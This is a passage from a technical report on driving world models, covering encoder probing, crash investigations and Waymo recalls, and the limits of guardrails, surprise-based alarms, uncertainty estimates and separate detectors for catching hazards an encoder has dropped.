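Tests of encoders have been somewhat more relevant. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) probed its encoder on Jester, a set of videos of people making hand gestures at a camera, where the gestures take up much more of the frame than they would on a road. *Sim-to-Real Traffic Scene Understanding by Decoupling Semantics from Caption Generation with V-JEPA* (Bui, Vo and colleagues, 2026) used frozen features from V-JEPA 2.1 to answer multiple-choice questions about real traffic videos, including where a pedestrian was looking and whether they were aware of the vehicle. Before any correction for consistency, 81.3%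 of the answers were right.

That figure covers nine kinds of question, with no separate score for gaze. The system also received the phase of each event, such as "recognition" or "avoidance", which may have hinted at whether the pedestrian had noticed the vehicle. It averaged the features over squares of 96 by 96 pixels, large enough to blend a distant pedestrian's head into the background. Even a high score on gaze would show only that the encoder keeps information about gaze, since the system never used V-JEPA to forecast.

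JAAD's labels would make a first test fairly little work. Researchers could run a driving world model on clips of pedestrians standing at the kerb, then train two probes to detect whether a pedestrian had looked at the car, one on the encoder's latent states and the other on the forecasts. The pedestrians who looked and those who didn't would need to stand in similar places and face similar traffic, so that the groups differed only in whether they had looked.

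## Crash investigations and recalls of driverless cars

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software didn't place her squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Investigators know this because the car logged its classifications and forecasts. Such logs are the best public evidence of what a driving system lost track of before a real crash.

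### Tempe, second by second

The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 71 kilometres an hour, and the woman was walking across from the left. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the logs to work out how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
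| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped considering the earlier positions, so it no longer had the woman's speed or direction. Once the class had stayed the same for a moment, the software had a short history again, but it also assumed that she would continue along her lane, the typical goal of a vehicle or bicycle. Until the last 1.5 seconds, it therefore always predicted that she would stay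 still or move parallel to the car.

A correct forecast would have given the car plenty of time to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and it could have stopped in that distance by decelerating at 2.7 metres per second squared. With 1.2 seconds left, it was about 22 metres away and would have had to decelerate at 8.4, more than the 7 that Uber allowed the software to use.

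Even then, the car waited one second before braking. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to use this delay in emergencies to check the hazard or let the human operator take over. The software would then brake as hard as it could only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking couldn't prevent this one, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 63 kilometres an hour.

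This delay probably mattered less than the bad forecasts. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and braking within that limit starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 kilometres an hour.

The software did not assign a typical goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away. It could still predict from a pedestrian's observed velocity that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. But it never classified this woman as a pedestrian, so its changing classifications of her explain more of the failure than the missing goal does.

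The crash involved all three failures this report distinguishes. The software registered the woman's presence but repeatedly discarded information about her motion, so it predicted her path incorrectly. In the last 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted her path correctly but made little use of the prediction. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor oversight of operators, so the software only partly explains the crash.

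After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. The company told investigators that its revised system would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This was Uber's own estimate for a crash it had already studied, and the revised system included many other changes. Still, the estimate suggests that the sensors had recorded enough data for the car to avoid her.

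The Tempe crash shows that missing information in a driverless car's internal state can be dangerous, but it isn't evidence about predictive training, because engineers wrote the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Training for good forecasts might well have prevented this particular mistake. Earlier positions are very useful for predicting the next one, so training would strongly favor keeping them.

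### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a woman. A driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then hit her and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with injuries. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes for Cruise. It found that the driverless car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

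After the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, it drove on instead of making an emergency stop. According to Exponent's analysis, as summarised in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, this happened because the car failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and wrongly estimated its own position.

The car's representation of its surroundings no longer included the woman's location. "Failed to detect" could mean that she was out of the sensors' view, or that the sensors recorded her but the software didn't recognise her in the data. Only the second would be a failure of encoding. The car decided to move based on this incorrect representation, so this doesn't look like a case of unused information.

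A system with a good memory could have inferred where the pedestrian was without seeing her. If a person in front of the car disappears at the moment of an impact, they may well be underneath it. But predictive training does little to make a model retain that inference, because a hidden person may barely change what the cameras record next. A simple rule that the car stays still after any collision until someone has checked around it would not depend on the model.

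The aftermath of the crash is a reason to be cautious about companies' own accounts. Cruise says that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash and its aftermath using an external report that Cruise commissioned, and the technical half of that report contains redactions.

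### What Waymo's recalls describe

Recalling a driverless car usually means updating its software or restricting where it may drive. The company files a report on the defect with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank on all four of its filings from May 2025 to July 2026. Sorting these failures therefore relies on how Waymo describes each defect and what it changed.

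| Recall | Vehicles | Reported events | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | Unclear |
| Stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Mis-forecast, then unused |
| Flooded lanes, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Probably unused |
| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | Dropped in 6 cases, unclear in 7 |
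| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11, no collisions | Unclear |
| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Possibly dropped |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions with gates and chains to how the system detected the object "or" how it responded to the detection. This wording is equally consistent with a camera-based model missing a chain across a driveway because it is so thin and with a car detecting the chain but planning badly. NHTSA had asked about seven of these collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more.

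### Passing stopped school buses

Waymo traces only the school bus recall to a forecast of what others intend. In the United States, drivers generally must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo explains in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped or slowed for the bus, then drove on to get out of the way because their software wrongly inferred that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle.

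The feature that keeps cars from blocking buses had caused no such problem until a software release in autumn 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intended behaviour. In experiments, Levy and colleagues found a similar side effect in learned features.

The trigger was a wrong forecast, but Waymo's remedy also made staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. This suggests that the system already had the information about the lights and the stop arm, but the planner gave it too little weight.

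NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo in Atlanta drove past a school bus's extended stop arm while students were getting off on the other side. The agency later asked Waymo about a letter that cited 19 such incidents in Austin, Texas. The NTSB is also investigating the Austin cases and has not yet determined a probable cause.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but the school bus incidents continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

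Most of the incidents happened after the update, but their weekly rate could still have fallen sharply. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the cars then drove with the new software for most of a year. The later incidents show that the fix didn't remove every cause, so the explanation in Waymo's filing may apply to only some of the cases.

### Floods and closed lanes

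The flood recall is the clearest example of a car not using information it had. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 64 kilometres an hour. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected "potentially" untraversable water and went ahead at reduced speed. This resembles the laboratory tests in which driving models described a pedestrian but planned too little braking. However, the word "potentially" leaves open that the software may have judged the water to be probably shallow, in which case the fault would be closer to a forecasting error.

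Waymo's cars failed in construction zones in at least two ways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them. The system as a whole dropped that information, but the filing doesn't show whether an early layer of the network had encoded the signs. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo says these cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, so it's unclear which failure caused each entry.

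The remedy addressed both possibilities. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is sensible because the planner can now act on an uncertain detection.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It was still working on a permanent fix in late November.

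Rivers also describes a Waymo that briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately holding traffic back. A model could forecast the movement of those police cars perfectly and still contain no information that other drivers must stay behind them. The public accounts don't establish that this explains the Waymo's maneuver, but the incident would be a good case for investigators to examine.

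The other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The car may have lost the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, as the Cruise car lost track of the woman. It could also have kept the instruction but wrongly treated it as no longer in force.

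Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. The SUV may have hidden the child from the car's sensors until the last moment, but NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Those were all reasons to expect a child. Investigators would need the car's logs to find out whether its software picked up those clues and whether it slowed down because of them.

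Waymo's filings document information that was missing or unused in a deployed system. None of them describes how the company trained its driving software, so they can't show whether a predictive objective was responsible.

### The failures and the overall crash rate

Recalls record failures but not uneventful miles, so they are a poor guide to overall risk. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports the company's claim of a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians. Both figures come from Waymo and depend on comparing its cars with people who drive on similar roads in similar conditions. But even if the true reductions are considerably smaller, the cars would still be much safer than human drivers by these measures.

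The failures in the recalls are also rare per mile. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week. The 12 school bus citations span just over seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. The true number of violations was higher, since the first one Waymo knows of didn't lead to a citation.

Driverless cars have driven too few miles for us to say much about deaths. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At 2 million miles a week, it would have reached about 240 million by the end of November 2026, though its growing fleet has probably driven more. Human drivers would be expected to cause between two and three deaths over 240 million miles, at the rate of one per 100 million miles that Liu and Feng use. A system as safe as a human driver would have a 9% chance of causing none.

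A low crash rate also doesn't show that a car handles every kind of hazard. Passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a collision, so a car could do it every time and its crash rate would barely change. Regulators learned of this behaviour from video and counts of violations, which record it whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Cars that run the same software can also fail together. Five Waymos drove into closed construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. Human drivers don't all have the same gap in what they recognise. Shared software makes repairs faster, and Waymo's school bus update reached all 3,067 cars in 12 days. But an update can introduce a fault just as widely, as the change to intent prediction did two months earlier.

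## Whether guardrails and monitors can catch what the model has dropped

Waymo's fix for cars that passed stopped school buses included a stricter rule about when the cars must stay put. LeCun proposes building AI systems around rules of this kind, so that the planner rejects any action predicted to cause harm. But if the rule is applied only to the latent state and the encoder has dropped the bus's flashing lights, the lights can't trigger the rule.

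### Guardrails inside the planner

LeCun calls the design objective-driven. The planner forecasts the result of each candidate plan in latent space, and built-in cost terms, or guardrails, rule out the harmful ones. With $\hat z_t$ as the predicted latent state at step $t$ of a plan with $H$ steps, one way to write this is

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} C(\hat z_H)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\hat z_t)\le 0\ \text{ for every } t.$$

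$C$ measures how far the plan ends from the goal. $G$ is the guardrail, which might be positive whenever the car comes within a metre of a person. The planner that Maes and colleagues built for LeWorldModel has $C$ but no $G$. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a fuller version, in which one part of the cost covers damage to the machine and violations of fixed rules, and is hard-wired so that training can't change it. A second part, the critic, learns to predict the future values of the first.

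LeCun said in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* that such systems would be "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which rely on fine-tuning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. He has held to this view despite a series of incidents with AI agents in 2026. He told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that the incidents were "totally preventable", and blamed badly designed sandboxes. On 12 October he said in Seoul that better architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

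A fixed constraint has the advantage of applying to every plan, including plans for situations that training never covered, and engineers can tighten it without retraining the model. They can also examine the forecast that led to a decision. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that explicit planning makes a system much easier to interpret, provided people can understand its latent states. The essay also notes that LeCun does not specify the guardrail terms.

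Guardrails are a good solution when a model has information but doesn't use it. Pushing Alpamayo 1.5's plans away from an obstacle at a known position, which is roughly what a guardrail does, prevented most of its collisions.

Guardrails and monitors are much less effective against dropped information. AMI Labs, which LeCun chairs, says that its models learn representations by "ignoring unpredictable details" and that systems using them will plan "subject to safety guardrails". The two aims conflict whenever a guardrail depends on an unpredictable detail.

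### Why two scenes can have the same cost

If the encoder gives the same latent state to two images of a junction that differ only in the colour of the light, the predictor makes the same forecasts for any given plan in both cases, so $C$ and $G$ also have the same values. The planner will therefore choose the same action at the red light as at the green one, however strict the guardrail is.

Suppose the light is red in 30% of scenes and the latent state contains nothing related to its colour. A rule that reads only this state can do no better than answer "red" with some fixed probability $q$. It is wrong when it answers "green" at a red light or "red" at a green one, so its error rate is

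$$0.3(1-q)+0.7q = 0.3+0.4q.$$

The lowest possible error is 30%, at $q=0$. That rule treats every light as green, so every error is the car driving through a red light.

The designer could instead treat every light as red. If running a red light is 100 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, this rule is better, with an average penalty of 0.7 rather than 30. But the car would stop at every green light, and the designer would have to know that the colour was missing. If the encoder drops mattresses, the equivalent precaution is never to drive, because a mattress could lie on any stretch of road.

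The general result is the data processing inequality, which also limits how much a latent state can hold about the future. Write $L$ for the light's colour, $X$ for the image, $Z$ for the latent state and $G$ for the guardrail's output. If each of the last two depends only on the one before it, then

$$I(L;G)\le I(L;Z)\le I(L;X).$$

The colour has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the latent state holds none of this information, the guardrail's output can't hold any either, whether engineers wrote the guardrail by hand or trained a huge network to compute it. The critic has the same limit if it reads the same state.

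The state will often contain a clue to what the encoder dropped, though. Suppose it omits the traffic light's color but keeps the cross traffic, which is moving in 90% of scenes with a red light and 10% of those with a green one. A rule that treats moving cross traffic as a sign of a red light is wrong only 10% of the time. But if the light is red in 30% of scenes, the rule still sends the car through a red light in 3% of all scenes, because no cross traffic is moving in them. A radio signal from the traffic light would remove the problem, because the guardrail would no longer depend on the encoder.

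### Surprise as an alarm

A monitor could also detect when events differ from the model's forecast. Researchers call the size of the prediction error "surprise", by analogy with experiments in which infants look longer at impossible events. An alarm based on surprise is attractive because nobody has to list the possible hazards first.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with V-JEPA, an earlier model in the same family as V-JEPA 2. The model encodes the frames so far, predicts the encodings of the next ones, and compares its predictions with the encodings of the actual frames. The test videos come in pairs, one possible and one impossible, that differ in a single event. In an impossible video, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. V-JEPA should have the larger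 error on the impossible video.

V-JEPA did so in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Guessing would score 50% on each. On a private IntPhys test set, V-JEPA did at least as well as people, even though it had no training in the task. But on GRASP, it did not do significantly better than untrained networks at detecting objects that changed colour, passed through each other or collided wrongly, all of which a car's monitor would need to detect.

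The results were much worse on a harder test with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The table compares results on the two tests, using figures from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Latent states | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent states | 87.2 | 57.5 |
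| Cosmos | Pixels, through an autoencoder | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| People | | not reported | 96.4 |

In Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment*, Garrido said one reason is that V-JEPA 2 takes in only a few seconds of video and retains nothing from before that.

Pairs also make the task easier than it would be on the road, where a car has no second video of the same moment to compare. An alarm needs a fixed threshold for prediction error, but some scenes are harder to predict than others. When Bordes and colleagues had the models judge single videos, accuracy was even closer to chance. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that prediction error rises and falls similarly in possible and impossible videos, which makes the average error highly sensitive to noise.

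Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether a fixed threshold on V-JEPA 2's prediction error could detect physically impossible events. In their simulated clips, a ball falls toward either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only above the platform, and falling through is possible only above the opening. The average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether it was above the platform or the opening, so above the platform the impossible event produced the smaller error. With one threshold for all clips, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on possible and impossible clips) was 53.9%. The threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip in which the ball landed on the platform.

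Hristov and colleagues found that, in models that receive actions, a wrong action raised the prediction error, as it should. But in other tests, replacing a video with a single repeated frame also raised V-JEPA 2's error, and shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered it. The error measures how hard a clip is to predict, which depends on many things besides whether the clip is physically possible.

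### What latent and pixel alarms respond to

Even a perfectly calibrated latent alarm has the same limitation as the guardrail, because it compares only the predicted and actual latent states. If the encoder gives the same output whatever the colour of the light, the light can turn red without changing either state or the measured surprise. The alarm can go off only later, if something that the state does include behaves unexpectedly.

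Surprise measured in pixels does respond to the light, but it also responds to everything else in the image. Suppose a distant light covers 100 pixels of a 224-by-224 image and leaves cover 10,000, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. If the light changes unexpectedly and the prediction for each of its pixels is off by 0.5, the total squared error rises by 25. If a gust of wind raises the typical error per leaf pixel from 0.10 to 0.12, the total rises by 44. An alarm based on total error will therefore react more to the wind than to the light.

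Checking each region separately helps, because the error per pixel is much larger at the light. A monitor can also allow for expected noise. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), which monitors robots, divides the prediction error by the variance the model predicted, so errors count for less where the model is uncertain. That would reduce the leaves' contribution, but it would also discount a real hazard in a place where the model always expects large errors. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to assign probabilities to images can rate abnormal ones as highly likely, because they capture local pixel patterns more than what the image shows.

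Surprise is better suited to detecting faulty sensors, which disturb much of the input at once. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) found that surprise grew in proportion to the injected noise in the type of world model that DreamerV3 uses.

Both kinds of alarm can also miss road hazards that are easy to predict, such as a light that has been red for ten seconds or a child running steadily toward the road. And both have to wait for the outcome before they can compare it with the forecast. If the model forecasts half a second ahead, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 7 metres during that wait.

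### Models that report their own uncertainty

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Quanta Magazine that V-JEPA lacks a proper way to represent uncertainty. LeCun also sees this as a goal, saying in the conversation with Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are.

*VJEPA*, whose V stands for "variational", is an attempt to do this. It predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state where an ordinary JEPA predicts a single point. An extension called BJEPA multiplies this distribution by a second one that encodes a goal or a constraint:

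$$p(z_{t+1}) \propto p_{\text{dynamics}}(z_{t+1}\mid z_t)\; p_{\text{constraint}}(z_{t+1}).$$

Engineers can replace the second factor without retraining the first, so the second factor serves as a guardrail in the form of a probability. But it too gives two scenes the same probability if they share a latent state.

A model's uncertainty can still reveal that its state is missing something. Suppose the state omits the traffic light, which is red for the car 30% of the time, but includes a waiting cyclist who crosses in front of the car whenever it is red. A well-calibrated model would forecast a 30% chance that the cyclist crosses. A guardrail that rejects any plan with more than a 1% chance of a collision would then hold the car back, without any information about the light. An ordinary predictor trained on squared error would instead place the cyclist 30% of the way across, which may not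 trigger the guardrail.

This works only when the missing feature affects something that the state contains. If there is no cyclist or visible cross traffic, the forecast can be confident and correct even though the light is red. The conference version of *VJEPA* says that its latent states suffice for control "when they preserve task-relevant predictive information", but whether they preserve it is in doubt here. Its experiments show that the method resists distracting noise, but they don't establish that its reported uncertainty rises before an accident.

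Other monitors detect bad forecasts rather than uncertain ones. *MEND* (2026) trains a detector, without labels, to find predicted latent states that are unlikely to follow from the current state and action. The detector can also help locate the error, since the fifth of image patches it rates most suspicious contains about a third of the total error. This could help catch a van that vanishes from the forecast. But the detector judges whether a forecast follows from the latent state, so it has no basis for flagging a light that is missing from both.

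### A second detector that reads the camera

A separate detector that takes its input directly from the sensors doesn't depend on the world model's encoder. Many cars already have one, automatic emergency braking. LeCun credits these systems with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions, although the study cited covers low-speed systems and rear-end crashes. Because the figure comes from cars with human drivers, it is good evidence that a simple detector can catch hazards that a far more capable driver misses, but it doesn't measure how much the detector would add to a driverless car.

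The tests with added obstacles are closer to that case, because an ordinary object detector found nearly all the obstacles that most of the driving models hardly reacted to.

A second detector helps less if it misses the same hazards as the world model. If each misses one hazard in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. But if the detector misses a fifth of the hazards that the world model misses, both miss one in 500. Shared misses are likely because fog affects both systems and overturned caravans are probably rare in both sets of training data. If the detector reads the world model's latent state, its misses are not independent of the world model's at all.

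The detector must also be able to overrule the planner, without a built-in delay like the one in Uber's software at Tempe.

### Probing for a list of features before deployment

Engineers can check for dropped features before a car goes on the road. They can list what the latent state has to contain, such as the colour of traffic lights, pedestrians' positions and speeds, and the stop arms of school buses, and train a probe for each. This has worked in the laboratory, for example with the ball in Pong and the patch in Pendharkar's images.

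Every feature needs its own test. Using linear probes on V-JEPA 2, Hristov and colleagues correctly identified 97.7% of the time which of four appearances a clip had, but only 57.9% of the time whether the event in it was possible. An engineer who tested only for appearance would have missed the poor result on possibility.

The tests also need a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a probe misses a feature less than once in 1,000 times, engineers need about 3,000 independent examples with no misses. They can easily collect that many examples of traffic lights, but it is hard to do so for rare objects such as mattresses.

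According to Kim, a common mistake in evaluating world models is to treat a successful probe as evidence about planning. A better test of the whole system, from Ma and colleagues, is to change one piece of evidence while keeping the task and candidate actions fixed, and check whether the ranking of the actions changes. A guardrail can be tested this way by showing the system the same junction with a red light and a green light and comparing the costs. If the costs are equal, probes can help determine whether the encoder is the cause.

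### Building risk into the latent state

Ma and colleagues accept that neither risk scoring nor better-calibrated probabilities can reliably recover what the latent state has left out. They therefore want risk to influence what the encoder learns. Their *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* suggests a training loss with four parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{dynamics}}+\lambda_v\mathcal L_{\text{value}}+\lambda_r\mathcal L_{\text{risk}}+\lambda_m\mathcal L_{\text{recovery}}.$$

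The first loss term is the usual prediction error. The others penalise errors in predicting how good a situation is, how close it is to danger, and how much room the car would have to recover. An encoder is penalised during training if it gives the same representation to two scenes that differ in any of these. The labels could come from measures of traffic risk or from simulation, and nobody has to identify which object caused the danger. But reward labels have the same advantage, and they are scarce when harm is rare.

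The proposal has three other parts. The system compares the consequences of different actions, and it keeps a memory of past failures and near misses to consult in similar situations. A separate safety filter accepts, changes or rejects each action. When the evidence is too weak to support an action, the system can gather more or wait. For example, a car turning left past a parked truck could creep forward until its cameras have a view of the far lane. This is a sensible response, but it requires the system to represent the truck as blocking its view. Ma and colleagues present the proposal as a research direction and report no experiments.

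### Which checks need someone to name the hazard

The replies differ in how much people have to anticipate.

| Check | Must someone name the hazard? | Can it respond to a feature the encoder dropped? |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail on the latent state | Usually | No |
| Surprise in latent space | No | No |
| Surprise in pixels | No | Yes, and to noise |
| Reported uncertainty | No | Only through effects on features in the state |
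| Separate detector | Yes, except for physical obstacles | Yes |
| Probes before deployment | Yes | Yes, if the feature is on the list |
| Training on risk and recovery | No, but it needs labels of danger | It may prevent the loss |

Most checks that don't need a list of what to look for read the latent state, so they can't detect what the encoder dropped. Comparing predicted pixels with observed ones avoids this problem but raises false alarms. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm in 10,000 checks would mean three or four an hour.

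A detector for physical obstacles is the most promising exception. Lidar or radar can measure that something solid is in the car's path without classifying it, so it can detect the mattress, the ladder and the escaped horse, and would also have detected the woman in Tempe. But a red light, a school bus's stop arm and an officer's raised palm matter because of what they mean, and the road beyond them may be clear. For these, engineers have to add the signal to the list or find training data in which ignoring it makes the model's predictions worse.
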